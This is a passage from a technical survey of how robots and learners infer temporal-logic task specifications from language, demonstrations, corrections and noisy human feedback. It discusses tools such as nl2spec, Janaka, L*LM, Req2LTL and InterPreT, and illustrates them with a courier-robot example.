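Hints of this kind still have to be translated into formulas, and until recently this was the weakest step. Several early systems therefore relied on people or demonstrations to correct a language model's output. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) presents DialogueSTL, which combines semantic parsing, a language model and clarifying questions to the user, with a few demonstrations to help it choose among the possible formulas. In its evaluation, the user was an "oracle" who knew the intended formula.

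*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets the user correct the translation piece by piece. A language model translates a sentence into a formula and lists which phrase became which fragment. The tool queries the model several times and shows the most common translation of each phrase, with the alternatives in a menu. The user can change, delete or add fragments. The tool then puts the user's fragments into the next prompt as given translations, and the model translates the sentence again.

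For example, one sentence read "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The writer meant that b must hold now or at the next step, G(a → (b ∨ X b)). The tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Once the user entered b ∨ X b as the fragment for the second half of the sentence, the tool produced the correct formula. In the courier example, the same misunderstanding would require the courier to act at an exact time instead of by a deadline.

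Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate and collected 36. On the first attempt, their tool translated 16 correctly with Codex, an OpenAI model, and 5 with the open model Bloom. Two earlier translators got 1 and 2 right. After at most three rounds of editing, the tool had translated 31 correctly with Codex. The remaining five included "once a happened, b won't happen again" and "a holds in every fifth step".

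The fragments seem to help the model as well as the user. Of 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom had not, Bloom translated 4 correctly when given Codex's fragments. But the researchers apparently did the editing themselves, and they knew the intended formulas. An ordinary user would need some knowledge of temporal logic to notice that X X b is wrong and know what to write instead.

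### Repairing a draft with demonstrations

Demonstrations can take over some of this checking. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, built a tool called Janaka that treats a language model's formulas as rough drafts:

1. The user supplies an explanation in words and a set of demonstrations. A language model, ChatGPT 4.0 in the experiments, proposes five formulas.
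2. Janaka gives each formula a numerical score for how well it fits the demonstrations. If one scores high enough, Janaka returns it.
3. Otherwise, Janaka combines the best drafts into a template and replaces randomly chosen parts with gaps.
4. A constraint solver fills the gaps so as to maximise the score.

One explanation was that users who log in to an app stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. With p for logging in, q for using the app, r for expiry and s for logging out, the intended formula was G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). The language model's first draft began with F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"). That draft is nearly useless, because the if-then is true at any step without a login, and one such step satisfies the whole formula. It therefore fitted every demonstration, and a simple accept-or-reject check would have accepted it. The score revealed the problem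 because, in one version of the scoring, "always" adds up the scores from every step while "eventually" counts only one, so a formula that holds throughout a trace scores higher. Janaka's repair raised the total from 0.60 to 8.79.

The repaired formula was G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))). It is much closer to the explanation, but an extra "always" makes it too strict. Once a user has logged in, it requires that user to be using the app, logging out or timing out at every later step. A user who logs out and returns the next day would violate it.

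In another case, the repair made the formula fit the demonstrations better but match the intended meaning less well. The explanation described a security system that, when a door or window opens, checks for motion until it detects an intruder and eventually sounds an alarm. The language model's draft did not fit all the demonstrations. Janaka's repair did, but the new formula also holds if the motion check runs forever, with no intruder and no alarm. Its score rose from 1.72 to 4.97, while its manual grade for matching the intended meaning fell from 3.75 to 2.50 out of 5. The demonstrations were all acceptable executions, so they could not show what the system must not do.

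Across 17 cases, Gupta and colleagues judged that Janaka improved 12 of the language model's formulas and that 16 of the final formulas adequately expressed the intent. They had written the explanations themselves and generated the traces from the intended formulas. The language model produced nothing useful from the traces without an explanation, and the solver found no useful formula within the time limit when it lacked the model's drafts. Under a second scoring method, repairs more often left at least one demonstration unsatisfied, because the solver maximised a total score and could accept a worse result on one trace to improve the others.

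### Asking a language model about traces

A learner can also avoid translating the sentence into a formula. In *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the person's description and then judges individual traces. With the courier's sentence in its prompt, the model would judge, for example, whether a pickup, another pickup and a delivery form an acceptable sequence. Judging a trace is easier than composing a formula. When the researchers asked a model for a complete automaton in exploratory tests, its structure seemed random.

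The learner finds the two smallest automata that agree with all labels so far, then a trace on which they differ, and asks the language model to label that trace. The model writes out its reasoning and must end with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A yes or no becomes a new label, and after an "unsure" the learner asks something else. The final automaton is always well formed and agrees with the examples that the person labelled, whereas a direct translation guarantees neither property.

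Without the option to answer "unsure", the model often reasoned that the description did not cover the case and then made up an answer anyway, which added unsupported features to the automaton. The courier's sentence does not clearly settle whether the robot may end its shift with a parcel on board, so a good answer about {p};∅ would be "unsure".

Demonstrations then fill the gaps. The learner gives each candidate automaton D a cost:

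cost(D) = −log P(demonstration | a robot trying to satisfy D) + λ × size(D)

The cost is low when D is small and makes the demonstrated behaviour unsurprising, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers tested this on the lava-and-water grid from their group's 2017 work, with a description that covered lava and recharging but left out the drying rule. In a demonstration, wind pushes the robot off its path into water, and it detours to a drying tile before recharging. This detour would be surprising if only lava and recharging mattered. The learner therefore adds a tentative label marking the direct route from water to the recharging tile as unacceptable, then searches again.

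When the learner asked the language model no questions, it failed to find an automaton that scored as well as the correct one within the allowed number of rounds. Asking more questions, up to 32 per round, generally improved the score, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. The demonstrations remained useful even when the description included every rule, because the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing them. This was probably because the language model, Mixtral-8x7B, gave unreliable answers. In a published transcript, it accepts the sequence "recharge, water" after checking only that the sequence contains a recharging tile. The learner stores and reuses each answer, so a mistaken "yes" can persist.

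*Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, a 2025 conference paper, also tests Angluin's L* algorithm in place of the search for distinguishing traces. L* did no better and was often worse, especially when the model could not answer "unsure". L* makes many queries that have little effect on the result, and each is another chance for a made-up answer. All this evidence comes from one task in one simulated world.

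### Reviewing the formula as a diagram

Language models have become better translators since 2023, and newer work focuses on helping people find the errors that remain. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Req2LTL, which shows engineers a diagram of the formula's structure. A language model breaks a requirement into a tree of time scopes such as "always", relations such as "if … then" and "until", and basic facts about the system. A program checks that the tree is well formed, and fixed rules convert it into LTL. The engineer can change a node in the diagram, or describe the mistake in words and have the model rebuild the tree.

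This division of labour follows from the errors language models made. On 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic facts but often combined them incorrectly, producing only 49 correct formulas when asked for a direct translation. For instance, one requirement prescribed how to calculate an angle "unless" the system switched to a single sensor module or the GPS signal returned. The intended formula used "until", so that the calculation continued until either event occurred. GPT-4o instead treated the absence of these events as another condition to check at each moment.

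With Req2LTL, the same model translated 88.4% of the requirements correctly. Ma and colleagues measured this with human review switched off, so the figure shows the value of the tree but doesn't measure the value of the diagram. On the same requirements, nl2spec reached 56.3% with GPT-4o. When the researchers removed the tree and had the model write LTL directly, accuracy fell to 65.2%.

Experts used the diagram to correct the 13 formulas that were still wrong. In one of them, the system had to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command, but the model had used F, "eventually". Replacing F with X in the diagram fixed the formula. The experts corrected all 13 within ten minutes, which shows that repair is quick once somebody knows which formulas are wrong. The study did not measure the harder task of finding 13 faulty diagrams among 112 without a reference.

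### Reading the formula back in plain language

Someone who isn't an engineer may prefer to correct a courier robot with a sentence rather than a diagram. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, a language model writes a formula in signal temporal logic, and a second component restates the formula in English. The user either accepts the restatement or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the language model tries again, for up to ten rounds. The second component receives only the formula. If it also received the user's request, it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula means, and the user could miss the error.

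One user asked for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula was F[0,300] closed, restated in English as the blind being closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that it had to stay closed throughout, and the translator changed F to G. The user didn't need to know what either letter meant. New requirements, clarifications and corrections all go through the same loop, so the translator determines from the conversation whether a remark adds to the formula or replaces part of it. The restatement then gives the user a chance to catch a mistake.

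The main test used 500 requirements and a program that simulated the user. The researchers had annotated a third of the requirements as missing information or prone to mistranslation.

| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
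| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

The third column, which the paper labels "accuracy", counts the formulas that an automatic judge accepted. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct, so the difference between accepted and correct is small here.

A separate test measured how much the explanations helped. In place of an explanation, the translator was told only that its formula was wrong and that it should try again, which is much like receiving a negative label. On this smaller set of requirements, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% accuracy with explanations and 89.9% without them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.0% and 50.0%.

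Weak translators couldn't always use a good explanation. The smallest model required both brakes to be available when the user had asked for either one, and it took seven rounds to change "and" to "or". In another session, the 3B model had to combine four requirements for a food-delivery robot. It got one requirement right by the fourth round, then repeated the same incomplete formula until the session ended, although the user kept restating what was missing.

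The loop also depends on the user reading carefully. When the researchers made the automatic judge accept wrong formulas 10% of the time, the share of accepted formulas from Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. Each session has several rounds, so the judge has several chances to accept a mistake. The strongest models lost only about two percentage points because most of their formulas were already correct.

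Real people used the system in 280 sessions, 40 requirements with each of seven models, and accepted a formula in 202 of them. With the four strongest models, they accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions and wrote only 102 corrections in total. This is good evidence that people can use such a system without reading formulas, but weaker evidence that they end up with the right formula, because the study does not report whether experts agreed with the ones participants accepted.

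An accurate restatement can still mislead. The courier's loose rule might be restated as "Whenever the robot picks up a parcel, it delivers a parcel then or later." Someone who assumes the robot carries one parcel at a time could easily accept this, but would probably object on seeing the robot pick up two parcels and make one delivery, which the rule allows. It would therefore make sense to show a distinguishing trace alongside the restatement, especially when the learner still has a close alternative to its formula.

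## What if the learner has no word for what went wrong?

Suppose the courier robot carries one parcel upright and the next upside down, and the person accepts the first delivery and rejects the second. The learner observes only pickups and deliveries, so both executions give the trace {p};{d}, which now has two opposite labels even though the person was consistent. A formula over p and d has only one value on a given trace, so no such formula, however long, can fit both labels.

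The learners described so far handle this badly. Roy and Huang's learner ends up with an empty version space. No formula of any size fits, so Neider and Gavran's solver keeps trying larger ones unless something stops it. Shah and colleagues' probabilistic learner treats the pair as a weak acceptance, so the person's objection has no effect.

When two identical traces get opposite labels, the learner can at least detect that something is wrong. But if the robot had also paused during the bad delivery, the person would have accepted {p};{d} and rejected {p};∅;{d}. Those labels fit the next-step rule, G(p → X d), so the learner could conclude that the robot must deliver immediately. No contradiction would appear until someone accepted a slow delivery of an upright parcel.

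The gap is in the labelling function, the program that turns sensor readings into true and false propositions. Engineers usually write it separately, and most methods for logical task specifications treat it as a black box, as *Do It for HER* (2026) notes. To repair the courier's specification, someone must add a proposition, such as "the parcel is upright", or change when an existing one is true.

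### Mistaken label or missing proposition?

The learner can start by replaying the two recordings and asking for both labels again. It has to replay them because the question "Is a pickup followed by a delivery acceptable?" has no correct answer here. If the person makes a random slip in one judgement out of ten, they will repeat a particular slip on a second viewing only one time in ten. Two unchanged labels are therefore good evidence of a hidden difference, but not proof, because a misunderstanding can repeat too. Someone who has changed their mind will probably relabel the older recording.

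The learner can also compare the raw sensor records. Two recordings will differ in many ways, including the route, the light and the colour of the parcel, so one pair leaves many candidate explanations, which further recordings narrow down. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on the fact that quantities a demonstrator controls vary much less between demonstrations than other quantities do. By the same logic, if the accepted parcels are all nearly upright but vary widely in colour, tilt is a better candidate than colour.

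A controlled comparison is better still. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the correction. The courier could likewise repeat a delivery with only the parcel turned over. But if no sensor detects the parcel's orientation, comparing records won't help, and the robot needs a new sensor.

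*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) automates this comparison for a robot that is learning when its skills work. It invents a new predicate, a yes-or-no property of particular objects, only when the existing ones cannot separate a successful execution of a skill from a failed one. It gives both executions to a foundation model, a large pretrained AI model, which proposes a property that differs between them. It then tests the proposed property on all recorded executions and keeps it only if it explains them well enough.

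That last check would also help with human corrections. A mistaken label produces a contradictory pair too, and a capable model can always find some difference between two pictures to explain it. But a false explanation such as "the parcel was brown" is unlikely to fit the other recordings. The SkillWrapper study did not test this on people's labels, because its robot observes for itself whether a skill succeeded.

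The quickest method is usually to ask the person what differed. Merker and colleagues tested how much a specific question helps, using a real robot arm carrying a mug and twelve participants. The robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, after showing the motion it had learned, or after naming the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two requests lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. These effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature from a list it already had. A courier without a proposition for orientation can't name that feature, so it would have to show the person both recordings and ask them to describe the difference.

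### Learning the rule and the words together

The answer may contain a word the learner doesn't know. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) assumes that once an agent has heard a new word, it can observe whether the word applies. *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019) drops this assumption.

Their agent has to stack ten coloured blocks into a tower that obeys colour rules it hasn't been told. It can measure each block's colour as red, green and blue values, but starts with no colour categories or words for colours. When it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks" and points at a block or the tower. The agent has to learn both the rule and what "red" and "blue" mean.

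The sentence is ambiguous even to someone who knows the colours. It can mean that every red block must sit on a blue block, or that every blue block must have a red block on it. The teacher objects as soon as no further stacking could produce an acceptable tower, so each correction marks a bad prefix. If the top two blocks break the rule, the teacher points at the tower. If a block on the table no longer has anywhere to go, the teacher points at that block. For someone who can see the colours, the gesture settles the meaning:

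| Top two blocks | Teacher points at | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red on a block that isn't blue | the tower | every red block must sit on a blue block |
| A block that isn't red, on blue | the tower | every blue block must have a red block on it |
| A block that isn't red, on blue | a red block on the table | every red block must sit on a blue block |
| Red on a block that isn't blue | a blue block on the table | every blue block must have a red block on it |

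The agent doesn't know the colours, so it uses probabilities to infer the rule and the colours together. When the teacher points at the tower, the two readings have these weights:

- every red block on blue: P(upper block is red) × P(lower block is not blue)
- every blue block under red: P(upper block is not red) × P(lower block is blue)

Before the agent has any examples of a colour word, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the word fitting a given block, so the first correction leaves the two readings equally likely. Suppose that after several corrections the agent thinks the upper block is red with probability 0.8 and the lower one is blue with probability 0.3. The readings then have weights of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the first has a probability of about 0.90. Only that reading makes the upper block red, so the probability that this block is red also rises to about 0.90.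 The agent stores the block's colour measurements as an example of "red" with a weight of 0.90, and judges later blocks by how closely they resemble the weighted examples.

The agent then adds the most probable rule or rules to its goal and plans a tower. If no tower can satisfy the rules with the colours it believes the blocks have, it assumes it has misjudged a colour and looks for the most probable set of colours that makes a tower possible. This works as long as the rules are right. If the agent has misread a rule, it may assign blocks the wrong colours to fit that rule.

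Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with two others. A naive agent acted at random, except that it never repeated a corrected move, and it remembered nothing between towers. A stronger baseline learned from "no" and the teacher's pointing but ignored the rest of what the teacher said. It could infer, for example, that blocks with colour measurements like this one must not go on blocks like that one. When two rules were possible, it broke one to see whether the teacher objected.

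The agents faced four sets of rules with 50 starting layouts each, and the score was the number of corrected moves. The language-using agent needed the fewest corrections on all four sets. It eventually made almost no mistakes on most of them, while the stronger baseline managed this only on the simplest, which had one rule. Its advantage was large when three rules all mentioned red, because it could reuse what it had learned about the word. The advantage was much smaller when three rules involved six different colours. Learning to recognise the colours was the main bottleneck.

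On the one-rule problem, the language-using agent ended with exactly the right rule. The baseline ended with 25 rules about nameless categories such as "C15", which a person would find hard to read or correct.

The teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the agent knew in advance how the teacher behaved and which two forms a rule could take. Colour is also much simpler to learn than a word like "fragile". Still, the experiment shows that an unfamiliar word is valuable because the learner can infer from it that a category is missing. The learner can't infer this from a bare "no", so in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023), the researchers had to choose rules whose colours the teacher would also name in some full correction. Otherwise, the agent could not have learned that those colour categories existed.

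*SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) later moved from blocks to real apples. A user asks a robot to put "the two granny smith apples" in a basket, but the robot doesn't know that variety. It can ask the user to show it one. It also logically infers from the request that exactly two such apples are present, and from the correction "No. This is a golden delicious" that the apple it picked is not a granny smith. In simulation and with real apples, the robot needed less data than versions without the conversation or the logical inference.

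### Turning an explanation into a proposition

Language models can now write a new proposition directly from an explanation. The most thorough test of this is by Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *InterPreT*. Their robot moves kitchen objects and starts with almost no predicates. It learns them in three steps, all using GPT-4:

1. The model reads an explanation, for example that the robot can't pick up a coaster because it is too large to grasp. It proposes the predicate "graspable", records it as false for the coaster, and makes it a condition for picking things up.
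2. It writes a short Python function that computes the predicate from measurements such as the size and position of each object.
3. If the function later disagrees with what the person says, the model revises it. One version of "on" required the upper block to lie entirely within the width of the lower one. When the person described a partly overlapping pair as stacked, the model changed the function to require only an overlap.

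After ten simple training tasks, Han and colleagues tested the robot on harder tasks with new objects and new combinations of goals. In simulation it solved 73% of them, while a system in which a language model wrote its own predicate functions without feedback solved 38%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the predicates, because a language-model planner solved 68% when it was given InterPreT's predicates and learned conditions, and none when it was given only a list of objects.

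When the robot learned to set a table from scratch, it solved only 37% of the hardest tasks, which was below the average. It solved all of the hardest tasks when it started with predicates from a simpler task of storing objects. On a real arm, the overall success rate was 40%, partly because longer plans gave the arm more chances to fail at a movement. A simulated training run took between 17 and 55 pieces of feedback. Rephrasing the feedback did not reduce performance in one of the simulated domains, but the study did not test incorrect explanations.

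InterPreT's predicates describe goals and the conditions under which actions work, so another learner would still have to find the temporal rule. But each predicate is a function that returns true or false at each moment, so a labelling function could use it. For the courier, the correction "that parcel was upside down" could become a function that checks the parcel's orientation in the camera image.

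A learner that adds a proposition after every remark will accumulate useless ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which edits the numerical features in a robot's reward function. A language model first decides whether the existing features explain the correction, and adds a new feature only if they don't. It then broadens features that are too specific and removes irrelevant ones. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for instance, it adds the distance to the laptop, extends that feature to all electronics, and drops the distance to a bowl.

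The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, using seven simulated navigation problems scored from 0 to 1. Both methods scored 1.00 when one feature was missing. When the features needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other method scored 0.69. In another test, twelve people typed corrections while watching a simulated arm, and they rated FLEX significantly better at understanding what they wanted.

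Broadening a feature relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for unusual personal preferences. If a person worried only about one old laptop, the robot would avoid every phone as well.

### Narrowing an existing proposition

The vocabulary may already contain the right proposition, but with too broad a meaning. The courier's d is true for any delivery, so redefining it as "the robot delivers a parcel upright" would separate the two executions without adding a new proposition.

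Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which makes such changes without a person's help. A simulated agent learns by trial and error to visit regions in a given order while staying in safe areas. If it keeps failing on one leg of the journey, AutoSpec tries four repairs in turn until one works well enough:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe area.
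2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It draws a boundary between starting positions that led to success and those that led to failure, and keeps only the successful side.
4. It adds a detour through another region in the specification.

Changing a region's boundaries affects the labelling function, and adding a waypoint or a detour affects the formula. Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every execution that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can strengthen a specification but cannot weaken one that is too strict.

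In one test, the target region included a blocked room where the agent got stuck. Shrinking the region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another test, splitting the starting region raised the rate from 40% to 80%. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time with AutoSpec and 20% without it. AutoSpec failed when paired with a learning algorithm that spread its attempts across the whole task. That algorithm never completed some legs, so there were no successful runs to learn from.

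The courier could use the boundary-drawing step with the person's labels in place of success and failure. The learner would gather the sensor readings from each delivery and look for a boundary between those from accepted deliveries and those from rejected ones. It would need examples of both, just as AutoSpec needs some successes.

AutoSpec's method of detecting problems would not work here, because it looks for tasks that the agent fails to complete. The robot with the upside-down parcel completes its task as specified, and only the person knows that anything is wrong. The guarantee also needs care, because a narrower d makes a rule that requires deliveries stricter but a rule that forbids them looser. If another rule banned deliveries at night, the robot could now satisfy it by delivering parcels upside down at night.

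### Relabelling the past

Adding a proposition removes the contradiction but does not determine the new rule. Let u mean "the parcel that the robot is handling is upright". The accepted execution becomes {p,u};{d,u} and the rejected one stays {p};{d}. Several formulas now fit:

| Formula | Parcel turned upright on the way, {p};{d,u} | Parcel tipped over on the way, {p,u};{d} |
|---|---|---|
| u: upright at the first step | rejects | accepts |
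| G(p → u): upright at every pickup | rejects | accepts |
| G(d → u): upright at every delivery | accepts | rejects |
| G u: upright at every step | rejects | rejects |

A learner that prefers small formulas would choose u, which does not constrain later parcels. It would do better to ask about the two traces in the table. The search also grows, because three propositions allow eight combinations at each step instead of four, which raises the number of possible three-step traces from 64 to 512.

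Defining u also affects the older examples. Suppose the person had already accepted several upright deliveries, and the learner stored only the trace {p};{d} for each. If it treats the missing u as false, those deliveries have the same trace as the rejected one and the contradiction returns. A learner that kept the raw recordings can run the new labelling function on them to recover the correct traces. Otherwise, it has to leave u unknown in the old examples or ask the person about them again.

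## How much human error can the learner tolerate?

Even a learner with all the propositions it needs can receive a wrong label. Suppose the courier robot picks up a parcel, drives for one step and delivers it, and a distracted person rejects the trace {p};∅;{d}. Roy and Huang's learner would then permanently discard the one-at-a-time rule, G(p → X(¬p U d)). A more tolerant learner keeps a formula until enough labels disagree with it. It can tolerate many mistakes if they are random, but far fewer if the person makes the same mistake every time.

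### Strikes instead of elimination

*Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback* (Wang, Trimbach and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that counts disagreements. A simulated robot moves around a 25-cell grid with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. After every move, the person must press one button for a good move or another for a bad one.

The learner starts with a list of LTL formulas built from templates such as "eventually x", "always x" and "x until y". It knows the layout of the grid, so it can work out which moves each formula recommends from the robot's current position. A formula predicts praise for those moves and criticism for all others. The lesson then repeats four steps:

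1. The robot makes a move that about half of the leading formulas recommend, so either answer counts against roughly half of them.
2. The person judges the move.
3. Every formula that predicted the opposite judgement gets a strike.
4. The formulas with the fewest strikes become the leading ones.

No formula leaves the list during a lesson, so one that collects a few undeserved strikes can recover when its competitors collect more.

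People teach longer tasks in a series of lessons. For a patrol between the table and the fridge, participants most often taught the learner to go to the table, then to go to the fridge, then to visit the table followed by the fridge, and finally to keep doing so, which is G F(table ∧ F fridge). The learner uses the formulas from one lesson as building blocks for the next, so it never has to search all formulas of the final size.

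### How many strikes condemn a formula

Wang and colleagues proved that a learner can find the right formula if the person makes at most n mistakes and the learner knows n. The proof uses a slower learner that tests one formula at a time. The robot follows each formula for m moves, long enough that any wrong formula leads it to make at least one bad move. Each time the person criticises a move, the learner counts a strike against the formula.

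Suppose the person makes at most two mistakes and the learner runs five tests on each formula.

- A wrong formula makes a bad move in every test, so it deserves at least five strikes. The person's mistakes can hide two of them, which leaves at least three.
- The right formula makes no bad moves. Every strike against it is a mistake, so it gets at most two.

Human error can give the right formula two strikes, so the learner rejects a formula only after three. It needs five tests, because with four, a wrong formula could also end with two strikes. In general, to tolerate n errors, the learner needs 2n + 1 tests and rejects a formula after n + 1 strikes.

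The proof doesn't depend on why the person errs, but it covers only low error rates. Testing one formula takes (2n + 1)m judgements, of which n may be wrong, so the tolerated share is n/((2n + 1)m), which is always less than 1/(2m). With ten moves per test (m = 10) and n = 2, that is two mistakes in 50 judgements, or 4%, and no choice of n raises it to 5%. The learner that people actually used should tolerate more, since it applies every judgement to all formulas at once, but the theorem gives no figure for this learner.

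### What people managed to teach

Wang and colleagues recruited 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to teach four basic tasks. Another 20 each taught three of five complex missions, after seeing one example of how to break a mission into lessons. One mission was to go to the table, then go to the charger and stay there.

Across all training sessions, 4,739 of 14,505 judgements (32.7%) disagreed with the researchers' LTL translation of the task. This rate is far above the theorem's limit of 1/(2m), which exceeds 32.7% only if a single move is enough to expose every wrong formula. Still, for each of the five missions, at least 60% of participants taught the robot a formula whose similarity to the target was 0.9 or more.

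The researchers computed the similarity by having a robot follow the learned formula 20 times from each of the 25 cells. The score is the share of the robot's moves that a perfect teacher of the target would praise. Two randomly generated formulas score 0.16 on average, so a score of 0.9 means the robot learned most of what the person wanted.

A high score does not show that the robot learned the right formula. A robot that has learned ¬table U charger, "reach the charger without touching the table first", scores 0.98 when the person wanted only F charger, because the two formulas lead to nearly the same move everywhere. Learning F charger when the person wanted ¬table U charger matters more, because the robot would be missing a prohibition, but it would presumably score about as well, so a threshold of 0.9 could count it as a success.

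A failed lesson did not always make the mission fail. In 25 of 59 runs, the final formula was closer to its target than at least one earlier formula was to its own. Only 63.4% of the participants' lesson plans contained every step the templates required, but many of the others also led to a good result.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a teacher who made random errors 32.7% of the time, the same rate as the participants. On the four basic tasks, their learner needed much less feedback than TAMER and COACH, two established methods that learn from human feedback without using formulas. The gap was larger with errors than without them. Neither TAMER nor COACH learned any of the complex missions, but this comparison favours Wang and colleagues' learner, which was taught those missions in smaller lessons.

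### "Stay at the fridge"

The learner failed to find the formula for one of the basic tasks, "Start at the fridge and stay there", which the researchers translated as G fridge. When the robot started elsewhere, participants were unsure how to judge its moves, and some praised it for approaching the fridge.

The praise was sensible, but it suited a different formula. If the robot starts away from the fridge, G fridge is already false and no move can make it true, so the robot gains nothing under that formula by approaching. Approaching does help satisfy F fridge, "reach the fridge at some point". A person who praises every step towards the fridge and criticises every step away is teaching F fridge well.

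This kind of error is systematic: the person makes it whenever the same situation comes up. Random errors behave differently. Suppose that two formulas, one of them the target, predict opposite judgements for a series of moves, so that each judgement gives a strike to exactly one of them. If the person errs independently 32.7% of the time, the wrong formula wins only if more than half the judgements are mistakes:

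| Judgements on which the formulas disagree | Chance that the wrong formula ends with fewer strikes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 51 | less than 1% |

The learner can overcome random human errors by collecting more judgements, as long as the error rate is below 50%. At exactly 50%, yes-or-no feedback carries no information. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports the same limit for a robot that learned actions instead of formulas. The robot learned its tasks completely when the rate of random errors in the feedback was below 50%, but failed at 50% and above.

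With the systematic error, the learner chooses the wrong formula every time, and a longer lesson only increases that formula's lead. The theorem does not help, because its n is a fixed limit, and if the person misjudges a move in every test, the number of mistakes grows with the number of tests.

The simulation could not have revealed this problem. Its errors were random, and the simulated robot always started this task at the fridge because it could not have completed the task otherwise. The simulated teacher therefore never met the situation that confused people, even though its overall error rate was the same.

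An improvement the researchers made after the first study could make such an error worse. Participants who successfully taught at least three of the four basic tasks had picked up and moved the robot 21 times on average, compared with nine times for the others. More starting positions give the learner more varied evidence, so in the second study the robot moved itself to a new cell whenever several formulas were still tied. This is a good idea for most tasks, but for "stay at the fridge", almost every new cell is away from the fridge, so participants may repeat the misplaced praise.

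Some of the 4,739 "errors" may also be reasonable judgements about a slightly different task. Most people who want a robot to stay at the fridge would want it to go back there if it were elsewhere, which is F G fridge, "get there and then stay". Other "errors" may concern something that no proposition records. A learner could check for this by looking at which runs its final formula's strikes come from. Careless mistakes should be spread over all kinds of situations. If nearly all the strikes come from runs that start away from the fridge, it makes more sense to ask the person what the robot should do there than to collect more judgements.

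### Learning with an error budget

Strike counting works on a list of formulas. A learner that searches for a formula with a solver can tolerate errors by treating labels as constraints that the formula may violate. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, do this with maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). An ordinary SAT solver has to satisfy every constraint, whereas a MaxSAT solver has to satisfy only the hard constraints and maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies.

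The encoding adapts Neider and Gavran's to finite traces. The constraints on the formula's structure and meaning are hard. Each label has one soft constraint, which is satisfied when the formula agrees with the person's label. The weights of the soft constraints add up to 1 and are equal by default.

The user also chooses a threshold κ (kappa), the share of the total weight that the formula may get wrong. The learner again searches in order of increasing size. At each size, the solver finds a formula with the least possible error, and the learner stops once that error is at most κ. It therefore returns a smallest formula that meets the threshold. With κ = 0, the learner must fit every label, as in Neider and Gavran's original method.

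Gaglione and colleagues tested this on 148 samples, each with 12 to 1,000 traces, generated from common LTL patterns. They then made a second version of each sample with up to 5% of the labels flipped at random. Each run had a 15-minute limit.

| Learner | Correct labels: timeouts | Correct labels: average formula size | Up to 5% flipped: timeouts | Up to 5% flipped: average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
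| Exact | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

A few wrong labels severely slowed the exact learner. Its formula also had to fit the flipped labels. Such a formula is usually long, and search time grows steeply with formula size. An error threshold of 0.001 hardly helped, because it allows no mistakes in a sample of fewer than 1,000 traces.

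The tolerant learner is faster partly because it accepts formulas that contradict some of the labels. When the labels are correct, the exact learner returns a smallest formula that fits all of them, so any shorter formula must contradict at least one correct label. With κ = 0.1, the tolerant learner's formulas were much shorter on average, although several of the target formulas have six or more parts. The comparison measured time and size but did not report how often the learner recovered the target formula.

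In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) give an example of how a tighter threshold can take much longer to meet. They applied a variant of their method for signal temporal logic to 300 labelled traces to describe one strategy of a robot that pushes objects. In 37 seconds, it found a formula of size 2 that misclassified 58 traces. Finding a formula of size 3 that misclassified 47 took 38 minutes.

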